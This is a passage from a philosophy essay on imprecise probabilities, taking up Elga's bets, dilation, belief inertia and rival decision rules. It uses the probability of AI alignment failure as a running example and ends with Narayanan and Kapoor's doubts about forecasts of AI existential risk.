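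The same problem arises for alignment. Suppose researchers knew only that solving it would take between 10 and 40 years at a steady pace. If they spread probability evenly over that range of years, the probability that 20 years are enough is 1/3. But the same range means that they solve between 1/40 and 1/10 of the problem each year, and 20 years are enough if they solve at least 1/20 each year. If they spread probability evenly over that range of rates instead, the probability is 2/3. Scientists meet such pairs of quantities in practice. For example, climate models can describe ice in clouds by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls. People who estimate the risk by counting the goals that an AI system might acquire face a similar choice of what to count.

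Jon Williamson, who defends precise credences, replies that how people choose to describe the possibilities already reflects some of their evidence. That is a good reply when they have a reason for the choice, such as a mechanism in the factory that sets the side length. It helps much less with the stranger's bag, where people could just as easily choose "toothpaste or not", "a tube or not" or "alive or not".

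He could also give up the principle and say that the evidence permits many precise credences. Elga's view allows this, because he holds that a perfectly rational person has exact credences but does not claim that each body of evidence permits only one set of them. But in the earlier example, deploying the system was the better choice below a probability of one in six, and holding it back was better above that. If his 10% and a colleague's 20% are both rational responses to the evidence, he has to tell her that her opposite recommendation is as well founded as his.

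### When a small extra reason settles nothing

Suppose the passer-by can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from 100 is red. With 45 red balls, she has no preference. If she thought the tickets equally good, a 46th red ball would make her choose the second ticket. But if her probability for toothpaste is a range from 10% to 80%, she still has no preference with 46 red balls, or with 44. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and the case of the extra signatures on the open letter for a pause was an example of it. With 81 red balls, though, she would choose the second ticket, because its chance of paying would be above her whole range for toothpaste.

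Small improvements will usually fail to change his choice too, because anyone's credence is unlikely to sit exactly at the balance point. But if his credence in toothpaste is 47%, he already prefers the toothpaste ticket when there are 45 red balls, whereas she prefers neither ticket and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them.

This matters for research as well as for bets. *Should you go with your best guess?* considers someone who cannot settle every question about a pause in AI development and decides to study the tractable ones. Suppose the probability functions in her credal set put the pause's effect on the probability of catastrophe anywhere from a cut of 4 percentage points to a rise of 3, and the study could shift each estimate by at most 1 point. Whatever the study finds, she still won't be able to say whether the pause helps, so the essay calls such research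 futile. Someone who put the effect at exactly zero would value the same study, since almost any finding would lead him to think the pause helps or hurts. But the essay's conclusion is too strong if several studies can add up, because four one-point shifts in the same direction would settle whether the pause helps.

### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

If she cannot say why the answer is 10% and not 12%, she may also be unable to say why her range stops at 30% and not 31%. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that if the evidence about the bag is too unspecific to single out one number, it is hard to see how it could single out two. The person using a range might answer that several ranges are reasonable, but then the person using a single number can say the same about several numbers. She might instead use a range from 0 to 1 whenever she does not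 know the objective chances. But people almost never know them exactly, so she could not then call any ordinary claim more probable than another, and surely some claims are.

The best answer is that a range's boundaries are vague. *Should you go with your best guess?* treats a range with exact endpoints as a rough model of a belief that has none. It describes the choice of endpoints as partly arbitrary, but less arbitrary than the choice of one number. Walley conceded, as Carr notes, that describing someone's beliefs completely with a range requires her to make distinctions as fine as a Bayesian's, but he usually treated ranges as partial descriptions.

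The deployment example somewhat supports the claim that a range is less arbitrary. If he moves from 10% to 20%, which the evidence does little to rule out, his recommendation reverses. If she moves from "5% to 30%" to "4% to 35%", she can still choose either option. But her endpoints matter when a threshold lies close to one of them. If a safety measure is worth taking only when the probability of failure is above 32%, her original range rules it out but the wider one does not.

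### Why not weight the functions and average them?

Carr thinks the appeal to vagueness leads back to a single number. If the edge of the range is blurred, some probability functions fit the evidence better than others, and the natural way to model this is to give each function a weight. But a person's credences about which credence the evidence supports already provide such weights. The person can use them to average the functions, and the average is a precise probability.

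Apart from the earlier question of where the weights would come from, she may be able to say that one function fits better than another but not how much better. Suppose she considers only 5%, 10% and 30%, and judges that 10% fits best and 5% worst. Weights of 9%, 80% and 11% respect that order and give an average of about 12%, which favours deployment. Weights of 11%, 45% and 44% also respect it, but they give about 18%, which favours holding back.

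Averaging probability functions can also lose a judgment they all share, such as that two events are independent. Suppose two committee members both think that failure at one laboratory is independent of failure at another. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, so her probability that both occur is 1/9. The other gives each 2/3, so his probability that both occur is 4/9. The average for each failure is 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 that both occur, but the average is 5/18. This result is defensible if the members represent rival hypotheses about the world, because a failure at one laboratory would then be evidence for the more pessimistic hypothesis. It is harder to defend if they represent different ways of weighing the same evidence, since both members think that one failure is no evidence about the other.

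### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr proposes that unclear evidence calls for a precise credence plus uncertainty about that credence, which ordinary probabilities can also express. The passer-by has some exact credence that the next object is toothpaste, but she is unsure whether it is the rational one.

This is a good answer to one of Joyce's arguments. He imagines a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Someone who treats every bias as equally likely must give probability 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to say that betting $100 on the die instead is definitely a mistake. Carr agrees but explains the doubt differently. A person can have a credence of 17/101, be unsure that her evidence justifies it, and so be unsure that betting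 on the die is a mistake. Her exact credence describes her state of mind and does not commit her to any view about how the factory makes coins.

Carr also allows that the evidence may fail to determine which credence is rational, but denies that we must therefore adopt a range of credences. Suppose a woman promises a lecturer £100 if he wears neon yellow trousers, and he arrives in a pair that may or may not count as neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether she owes him the money, but that doesn't oblige her to pay in some indeterminate way.

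Carr accepts that the proposal does not provide a number, because a theory on which people should be unsure which credence is rational would undermine itself by specifying one. On the simplest version, people act on the credence they have, whatever their doubts about it. A minister whose credence is 10% but who suspects that the evidence supports 20% would therefore go ahead with deployment, which seems wrong when the whole decision rests on the figure she doubts. She could instead adopt the average of the credences she thinks may be rational, but then she would again have to decide how much weight to give each one.

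Carr's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because Carr argues only that precise credences are always permissible. Levi, Walley and Joyce hold something like the view that thin evidence forbids them, and I think Carr has the better argument on that point.

 

But a range may be permissible too, and that is all she needs in order to keep hers.

### When learning widens a range

A worrying test result widened her range from "5% to 30%" to "14% to 56%", although evidence usually makes people's opinions more definite. This need not be troubling, because a reassuring result could have narrowed the range. Suppose the worrying result has a probability of 60% if alignment fails and 20% if it succeeds. The reassuring result then has a probability of 40% if alignment fails and 80% if it succeeds, and it would have narrowed her range to about 3% to 18%.

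In some cases, however, her range widens whatever she learns. Philosophers call this dilation, and Roger White's coin is the best-known example. Suppose the stranger knows whether the next object is toothpaste. He writes "toothpaste" on one side of a fair coin and "not toothpaste" on the other, putting the true label on the heads side. He then paints over the coin's original markings so that the passer-by cannot tell which side is heads. Before he tosses the coin, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "toothpaste" showing.

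Since the true label is on the heads side, the coin has landed heads if the next object is toothpaste and tails if it is not. Take a function that gives toothpaste a credence of c. Before the toss, it gave c/2 to "heads, with 'toothpaste' showing" and (1 − c)/2 to "tails, with 'toothpaste' showing". These add up to 1/2, so its new credence in heads is c/2 divided by 1/2, which is c. Her range for heads is therefore now 10% to 80%. If the other label had come up, it would have been 20% to 90%, so looking at the coin was sure to replace her exact 50% with a range.

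White finds this absurd, because a label she knows so little about should not affect her opinion of a fair coin. The change in her opinion also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which roughly requires people's present credences to match the credences they expect to have later. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that the principle and Joyce's account can together lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's case.

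Defenders of ranges reply that each function in the set behaves properly. It assigns heads 50% before the toss, which is the average of c and 1 − c, the two credences it might assign afterward. The label is irrelevant only if c is exactly 1/2. Someone with a precise credence of 10% in toothpaste would have to lower their credence in heads from 50% to 10% on seeing the label, which feels almost as odd. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that the oddity comes from learning that two claims are either both true or both false, which also surprises people with precise credences.

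This explains why the range widens, but the widening still creates a practical problem. Before looking, the passer-by would happily pay $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Afterwards, the ticket might be worth as little as $0.10 or $0.20 to her, and if she is cautious she will refuse to pay $0.40. She may therefore prefer not to look, even though looking is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that someone with precise probabilities never expects to lose by taking free information into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an attempt to save part of this result for ranges, but accepts that dilation weakens it.

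### Ranges that never narrow

The opposite problem affects anyone who tries to express complete ignorance with a range from 0 to 1. Suppose a piece of evidence has probability a if alignment fails and b if it succeeds. A function that began with credence c in failure moves to

ac / (ac + b(1 − c))

As long as a and b are both above zero, the result is 0 if c is 0 and 1 if c is 1. Every value in between also comes from some starting credence, so the range after learning is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. More results of this kind would also leave the range unchanged, however many there were.

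Walley was not persuaded. He thought a range from 0 to 1 was a trivial model of a trivial state, and recommended ranges that come close to it but exclude the extremes. Unlike the full range, these respond to evidence. After five independent results, each three times as probable if alignment fails as if it succeeds, a range of 1% to 99% becomes roughly 71% to almost 100%. But a lower end of one in a million would rise to only about 0.02%.

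Peden (2024), in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, describes a dilemma that White and Aron Vallinder have pressed about how wide the range should be at the start. If beliefs should reflect only the evidence, someone with no evidence has no grounds for excluding extreme probabilities, but if she keeps them, she cannot learn from new evidence. If she excludes them in order to learn, something other than evidence has shaped her range. This is a serious problem for the claim that a range records only what the evidence leaves open. It is less serious for someone judging alignment risk, who has some evidence, but she too must have had a range before she had that evidence.

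A range that excludes 0 and 1 can still stay wide however much evidence arrives. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, defends credal sets but describes one with this problem. A person watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it repeats a pattern. Every probability function in her set gives 50% to a repeating pattern and 50% to a fair coin, but the functions differ over which patterns are likely. After a thousand 0s in a row, some functions put the probability of a repeating pattern close to 1. Others gave patterns that begin with a long run of 0s so little initial probability that they still favour the coin. Each function would favour a repeating pattern after enough 0s, but however long the run, some functions in the set still favour the coin. The bottom of her range therefore stays near zero, and this could not be seen from the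 starting figure of 50%.

Very wide ranges can lead to worse decisions even when evidence narrows them. Radzvilas and colleagues simulated players who bet on coins of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, a player saw four tosses and could then bet on the next one or abstain. The precise player began by treating every bias as equally likely. The imprecise players began with sets of probability functions, some leaning towards heads and some towards tails, and used nine decision rules. On average, the precise player earned significantly more than any of them. The imprecise players learned more slowly, so they bet wrongly or abstained while the precise player was already profiting from early results. Abstaining did not protect them from net losses, because they had fewer winnings to offset their losing bets.

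A defender of ranges can fairly object that the researchers chose a problem that suits the precise player. Every toss of a given coin has the same probability of heads, the players know this, and they see thousands of tosses. Narrower sets would also have done better, although Radzvilas and colleagues point out that such sets would have represented the players' initial ignorance less well. Decisions about advanced AI come with much less feedback, so slow learning would forgo fewer easy gains. With so little feedback, a range that is wide now may also be nearly as wide when governments and laboratories have to decide.

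## Can someone with a range of probabilities choose consistently?

Someone with a single probability can calculate one expected utility for each option and pick the option with the highest. If someone has a range instead, each option has many expected utilities, and different probability functions in the person's credal set may rank different options highest. The person then needs a further rule to choose. Elga argued that no such rule is acceptable and concluded that a perfectly rational person never has a range.

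### The main decision rules

The passer-by's credence that the stranger's next object is toothpaste runs from 10% to 80%. Suppose she cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and can choose ticket T, which pays $100 if the object is toothpaste, ticket N, which pays $100 if it is not, or $25 in cash. T has an expected value of between $10 and $80, and N of between $20 and $90.

In the table, E(a, p) is the expected utility of option a under the probability function p, and "lowest" and "highest" are its lowest and highest values across the credal set.

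| Rule | She may choose a if | Her choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | for every alternative b, some p gives E(a, p) ≥ E(b, p) | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | some single p gives E(a, p) ≥ E(b, p) for every b | T or N |
| Maximin expected utility | no option has a higher value of: lowest E(a, p) | Cash |
| Hurwicz | no option has a higher value of: α × highest E(a, p) + (1 − α) × lowest E(a, p) | N, unless α is below 1/14 |
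| Minimax regret | no option has a lower value of: highest [best E(b, p) − E(a, p)] | N |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | no option has a higher value of: sum of w(p) × φ(E(a, p)) | Depends on w and φ |

Maximality is the most lenient of the six rules. It excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every function. It allows the cash because the cash is better than T if the probability of toothpaste is 10%, and better than N if it is 80%. E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule without some further conditions he added, allows an option only if at least one function ranks it first. It excludes the cash because one of the tickets is always worth at least $50. The two rules agree when there are only two options.

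The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for maximin expected utility in 1989. Someone who follows this rule compares options by their worst cases, so the passer-by takes the cash, although no probability in her range makes the cash the best choice. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule averages the best and worst cases, and the weight on the best case, α, measures how optimistic she is. The rule is the same as maximin when α is 0 and as maximax, which considers only best cases, when α is 1.

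Under minimax regret, she compares each option with the best one available under the same probability function, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The cash can fall $65 short (when N is worth $90), T can fall $80 short and N only $60, so she picks N. Oddly, adding an option she would not choose can change her choice. Suppose she could also take a bet that wins $170 if the object is toothpaste and loses $80 if it is not. The largest shortfalls are now $100 for N, $95 for the cash, $80 for T and $145 for the new bet, so she switches from N to T.

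Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed smooth ambiguity aversion in 2005. Each function gets a weight w, and φ is a curve that rises ever more slowly, so that low expected utilities count for more. If 10% and 80% get equal weight and φ is the square root, she values N at about $49, compared with $55 if she simply averaged the two probabilities. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the rule comes to maximin. She may still ask where the weights come from, but the rule does not use them to produce a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a model of this general kind might be a genuine rival to credal sets, but that it departs just as far from orthodoxy.

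Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also discusses interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below some alternative's lowest. This rule is too lenient. Suppose one ticket pays $2 if the object is toothpaste and $4 if it is not, while another pays $1 and $3. The first always pays a dollar more, but the passer-by could still choose the second, because its highest expected value is $2.80 and the first ticket's lowest is $2.40.

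### Elga's two bets

The stranger now offers the passer-by two bets. On bet A, she loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it is not. On bet B, she wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it is not. He offers A first, then B. She knows in advance that both are coming, and she learns nothing about the bag in between. She gains $5 whatever comes out if she accepts both bets, and nothing if she refuses both.

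Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of them. Anyone with a precise credence does. If that credence is x, the expected values are

A: 15(1 − x) − 10x = 15 − 25x

B: 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10

so A is worth accepting when x is below 60%, and B when x is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, and many are both. A precise person need not accept both, however. At 90%, B alone has an expected value of $12.50, which is better than a certain $5.

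For the passer-by, A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, she is allowed to refuse A and then refuse B. If she does, she gives up a guaranteed $5 that she knew she could get by accepting both.

A narrower range would not protect her, because similar bets exist for any range. If the range for alignment failure is 5% to 30%, the first bet could win $20 if alignment succeeds and lose $80 if it fails. The second could win $90 if alignment fails and lose $10 if it succeeds. Together they guarantee her $10, yet she may refuse each of them. Peter Hammond had published a very similar problem in 1988.

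Levi knew that his rule had this consequence and accepted it. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible. He asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money refusing both bets, and to agree that something has gone wrong, but he admits that he has no further argument.

### Repairs that Elga rejects

The passer-by could secure the $5 by betting according to the midpoint of her range. She would then treat toothpaste as 45% likely and accept both bets, but she would also have to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. She adopted a range because her evidence did not support a single number, so it would be strange if it supported a single price. As Elga says, the midpoint rule removes the point of having a range.

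In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) added that the rule is even worse than he had thought. He had claimed that someone who follows it bets like a person with precise credences, but the philosopher Sarah Moss showed that this is false. To see how it could fail, suppose the next object must be toothpaste, a jellyfish or something else, and the credal set has three functions, each giving 60% to a different one of these and 20% to each of the other two. Every possibility then has a range with a midpoint of 40%. Someone who follows the rule and judges each ticket separately would pay $0.39 for a $1 ticket on each possibility, spending $1.17 in total and getting back exactly $1.

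Minimax regret has a similar weakness. For a choice between accepting and refusing a bet on a single claim, it gives the same answer as the midpoint rule, so she accepts both A and B but has to bet at an exact price.

Another proposal lets her actions change her beliefs. If she refuses A, her range narrows to between 60% and 80%, the credences at which refusing makes sense, and she then accepts B. Elga objects that refusing A doesn't change her evidence. Under this proposal, someone unsure whether it will rain would become confident that it will by putting on a poncho, or that it won't by putting on a suede jacket.

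She could instead keep her range, plan to accept B if she refuses A, and then follow the plan. In a close variant she makes no plan, but she counts refusing both bets as irrational even though each refusal would be acceptable alone. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who also has a wide range and cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A before being offered B. In another she was never offered A. Each choice about B has the same possible results in both situations, so Elga concludes that she cannot be free to refuse B in one and obliged to accept it in the other. He thinks that if breaking a plan does not bother her, a rule against doing so is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

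Sally's earlier refusal gives her no new reason to want B. But her beliefs and values leave her free to accept or refuse B, so keeping the plan never requires her to do something she thinks is worse. People who keep such plans also avoid sequences of choices that are certain to leave them worse off than another sequence they could have chosen. Sparing mirrors has no comparable benefit. This makes planning a sensible policy for people with ranges of probabilities, even if breaking a plan is not irrational in itself.

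### Thinking ahead

In 2010 Elga claimed that maximin also allows people to refuse both bets, but he withdrew the claim in errata that credit Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. At first sight maximin even seems to require refusing both, since A alone could be worth −$5 and B alone −$7.50.

The mistake was to treat the bets separately. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the passer-by's reasoning. If she has accepted A, adding B guarantees her $5, while refusing B leaves her with a lowest expected value of −$5, so she will accept it. If she has refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50 and refusing it is worth $0, so she will refuse. So when she considers A, she is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and she accepts.

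She would refuse B if it were offered alone but accept it after accepting A. This does not conflict with what Elga says about Sally, because holding A makes B safe to accept. If she has refused A, she treats B as she would if A had never been offered.

The same reasoning works for any rule that gives each final position a single score and scores a certain $5 above nothing. If she would refuse B after refusing A, then refusing A leaves her with nothing. If she accepts A, she can add B to get the $5, so she will end up with that or something she scores at least as highly. Mahtani notes that maximax and the Hurwicz rule also escape the puzzle. A maximax chooser with this range accepts A alone, because its best case is $12.50.

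According to Chandler, this works only if she knows that she will choose rationally when B arrives, that her beliefs about the bag will not change, and that she will remember what she did about A. She must also know her own credal set. Chandler proves that under these conditions maximin never leads to refusing both A and B, whatever the range. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, she can still refuse both. Thinking ahead helps less under these rules because they leave her free to accept or refuse B whatever she does about A.

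Mahtani doubts that people with ranges can predict their own choices in this way. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. Someone may gladly buy it for $0.01 and refuse it at $0.99, but decide on a whim at $0.45. If the bookmaker loses the betting slips and repeats the offer five minutes later, she may change her answer. Mahtani thinks this instability is the typical sign of an imprecise credence. Someone who cannot tell whether she will accept B cannot use that choice to decide about A.

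Mahtani therefore wants a rule that allows unstable betting in general but still makes it irrational to refuse both of these bets. Maximin fails the first requirement and the permissive rules fail the second. That leaves planning and judging whole sequences of choices, since both approaches let a person bet on a whim except when several choices belong to one plan. Mahtani also points out a problem with Elga's view. If rationality requires stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word, since refusing both bets is foolish in that sense.

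This describes well how most people with ranges behave, but it is a weaker objection to maximin as advice, because a person or agency that has publicly adopted a rule can predict its own choices. Mahtani allows for something similar in a note about someone who always accepts when her evidence and preferences do not settle a choice. Such a person would accept A and then B, and collect the $5.

### A rule that looks only forward

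Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to keep the passer-by from refusing both bets, without using maximin or letting past choices affect later ones. Under Sud's rule, the passer-by considers the sequences that could follow each action and chooses the action that guarantees a good sequence, if there is one. If she refuses A, she may later refuse B and complete the one bad sequence. If she accepts A, the sequence will be good whatever she does about B. She must therefore accept A, and can then accept or refuse B. Someone offered only a single bet may make any choice that E-admissibility permits.

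Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same claim, but shows how it fails with more options. In the example, a game-show contestant picks door 1, 2 or 3, and later picks door 4, 5 or 6. The prizes depend on whether some claim is true. Door 4 pays $4 if it is true and loses $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 pays $2 either way. The table gives the total in dollars for each pair of doors, first if the claim is true and then if it is false.

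| First door | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

Sud's contestant has a range from 0 to 1, but a range from 10% to 80% is wide enough to cause the same problem. The best second choice is door 4 if the claim is 80% likely, door 6 if it is 45% likely and door 5 if it is 10% likely, so the contestant may pick any of them. Doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6 in both cases, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 3 and 6 in both cases. Whichever door the contestant opens first, a permissible second choice could therefore produce a total that another pair of doors beats in both cases, and looking forward cannot prevent this.

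Someone who plans both choices and keeps to the plan avoids this difficulty. A maximin chooser who thinks ahead also avoids it by opening door 3 and then door 6, which guarantees at least $9.

### Is it so bad to be allowed to refuse both?

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reject Elga's premise and argue that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, reports their view that a decision rule should never oblige anyone to take a sure loss but need not forbid every sequence of choices that ends in one. Under E-admissibility, the passer-by may refuse both bets or accept both.

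They compare her with someone who cannot rank two goods, such as a career in law and one in music. Suppose this person can attach a small bonus to one career today and choose between them tomorrow. She might attach the bonus to one and then choose the other, which would leave her worse off than if she had attached it to the career she chose. If any attitude that permits this result were irrational, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could rationally regard two goods as impossible to rank. That conclusion seems too strong.

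The comparison is a good defence of her range, but a weaker one of refusing both bets when they came a minute apart and she knew about both. She could have avoided the loss, without giving anything up, by deciding about them together.

The defence is stronger when the choices are further apart in time. Moss argues that people can rationally reject both offers if they have really changed their minds between the two choices, which usually takes time and effort. Sud adds that if nobody tells the person about B when she decides about A, refusing both is unfortunate but not irrational.

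Even if every rule for acting on ranges had some fault, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that wouldn't mean someone with a range of probabilities must believe a single number instead. This fits the earlier distinction between what someone believes and how she should choose.

### Ellsberg's choices made in sequence

Protecting the $5 can also mean giving up one of the original reasons for having a range. In Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are red, people usually choose a bet on red (I) over a bet on black (II), and a bet on black or yellow (IV) over a bet on red or yellow (III). Bradley imagines someone making these choices one after the other, with a separate draw for each pair of bets and the first ball returned to the urn before the second draw.

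Let b be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3, and let each prize be $100. The usual choices, I and IV, have a total expected value of $100. Choosing I and III is worth 133.33 − 100b dollars, which is more if b is below 1/3. Choosing II and IV is worth 66.67 + 100b dollars, which is more if b is above 1/3. The usual choices therefore maximize expected value only if b is exactly 1/3, where all three pairs tie. If bet II paid one extra cent, then for every value of b some other pair would have a higher expected value than the usual one, but people who dislike the unknown mixture would hardly change their minds for a cent.

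Sud's rule therefore cannot justify Ellsberg's choices, and neither can any other rule that requires a whole sequence of choices to be best under a single function. Bradley makes the same objection to two other replies to Elga. In Moss's theory, a person identifies with one function in her set and rarely switches to another. In Susanna Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether the passer-by may refuse A and indeterminate whether she may refuse B, but she definitely may not refuse both, because refusing both is not best under any function in her set.

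Maximin allows the usual choices. Bradley says it requires them, which is right if the agent judges the two choices separately. But she solved Elga's puzzle by adding up the results, and if she does the same here, II and III together are also worth exactly $100 under every probability function. Maximin then allows her to choose II and III as well.

Precise credences fail this test as well, so it is no reason to replace a range with a single number. The test matters only to someone who thinks Ellsberg's choices are reasonable. Bradley also objects more generally that maximin ranks almost all options. Someone who adopted a range because she could not compare two options may not want a rule that ranks them.

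### Paying not to know

He would never pay to avoid free evidence, provided that he expects to use it well. He can always ignore the evidence and do what he would have done anyway, which on average is worth the same to him as not looking. If some result would lead him to a better choice, looking is worth more. Good published a proof based on this idea in 1967.

Suppose his credence in toothpaste is 45% and he is offered bet A alone, which is worth $3.75 to him. He can first run a free test that has an 80% chance of coming out positive if the object is toothpaste and a 20% chance if it is not. A positive result, which has a 47% chance overall, would raise his credence to about 77%, and he would refuse the bet. A negative result would lower his credence to about 17%, making the bet worth about $10.75. Testing first is therefore worth 0.53 × $10.75, or about $5.70.

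White's painted coin shows that the passer-by can be in a very different position. If she does not look at the label, she buys a $1 ticket on heads for $0.40 and expects to gain $0.10. If she looks and follows maximin, she refuses the ticket whichever label she sees, because her credence in heads is now a wide range. Looking therefore loses her the expected $0.10, so she should be willing to pay up to that much to avoid it. Seidenfeld seems to have been the first to demonstrate this feature of maximin, which the errata cite as a reason to doubt the rule.

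Paying is not worthwhile under any single function in her set. Under the function that gives toothpaste a probability of 30%, a label reading "toothpaste" gives heads a probability of 30%, and the ticket is not worth buying. If the label reads "not toothpaste", heads has a probability of 70%, and buying gains $0.30. Someone with these precise credences would expect to gain $0.15 by looking and $0.10 by not looking. The passer-by loses this advantage because her worst case comes from a different function after each label. After "toothpaste", it comes from the function that makes toothpaste least likely, and after "not toothpaste", from the one that makes it most likely.

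E-admissibility and maximality both allow her to buy or refuse the ticket after she looks at the label. If she expects to refuse it, she may also pay to avoid seeing the label, but does not have to. Bradley mentions the value of information as a problem for maximin, and cites a 2016 paper he wrote with Steele on whether free evidence can be bad.

Planning solves this problem too. If she decides to look and then buy the ticket whatever the label is, she expects to gain $0.10 under every function in her set. Paying to avoid the label is worse than this plan under every function, so she has no reason to do it. But the plan works only if she keeps to it after seeing the label, and a maximin chooser who reconsiders at that point will abandon it.

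### Which rule avoids which failure

The table shows how each way of choosing handles the three cases. The results for maximin, Hurwicz and smooth ambiguity aversion are for someone who thinks ahead. "Only as a tie" means that one extra cent on bet II would rule out the usual Ellsberg choices.

| Way of choosing | Can she refuse both of Elga's bets? | Can she pay to avoid the coin's label? | Can she make the usual Ellsberg choices? |
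|---|---|---|---|
| Precise expected utility | No | No | Only as a tie |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, one choice at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | Yes, and she must if the price is low | Yes |
| Hurwicz | No | Yes, if she is pessimistic enough | Yes, if she is pessimistic enough |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | No | Yes, if φ curves enough | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | No | Only as a tie |
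| Sud's rule | No | Does not cover this choice | Only as a tie |
| E-admissibility applied to whole plans | No | No | Only as a tie |

Minimax regret does well in these cases, but adding an option she would not choose can still change which of the others she picks. Her best reply to Elga is to apply E-admissibility to whole plans and then stick to the plan she chooses. Within each plan, she will then act as if she had one of the precise credences in her range, without having to believe that it is the right one. If she also wants to make Ellsberg's choices as more than a way to break ties, maximin allows this, but she will sometimes have to pay to remain ignorant.

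## Can present evidence fix the probability that alignment fails?

Her range of 5% to 30% would cause little trouble if evidence were about to narrow it. The two of them could wait for the results and would end up close together wherever they started. Two insurers who disagree about a new model of car need only a few years of claims to settle the matter, but it is much less clear what would settle a disagreement about AI.

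### Past cases, theory and judgment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on existential risk from AI, mainly the risk that it causes human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a theory the sceptic also trusts, or asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgment.

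Car insurers estimate risk by counting crashes among a reference class of similar drivers. There is no uniquely correct class, and estimates for one driver might differ by 20% depending on the data, but insurers can tolerate that. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015, which would have been the first of its kind, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That may be slightly too strong, since we can learn something from the industrial revolution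 about how societies absorb new technology, but this would hardly help anyone choose between 5% and 30%.

Theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to estimate the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. As a result, they understand the probability of this extremely rare event fairly well.

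Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

A reader of their essay also pointed out that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out efforts to reduce it. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and climate scientists can describe a future without any effort to cut emissions. AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean. Two forecasters who both put the probability of failure at 10% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

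That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses, however good the forecaster's record on other questions. They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, because a government should be able to justify a burdensome rule to the people it burdens. They don't object to the forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies.

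Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make vaguer claims about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares two probabilities. Governments also have to plan for nuclear escalation, although only one war has involved nuclear weapons. If they acted only on risks with good statistics, they might spend more on asteroids than on much more likely dangers.

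Numbers also help people see what their beliefs imply. Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% probability to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first person's probability of catastrophe can rise to one in 10,000 at most, because the probability they gave to both events happening cannot exceed the one in a million they gave to catastrophe. The second person's can rise to 12.5% at most. If the attack would terrify the first person, then one in a million did not accurately describe their view.

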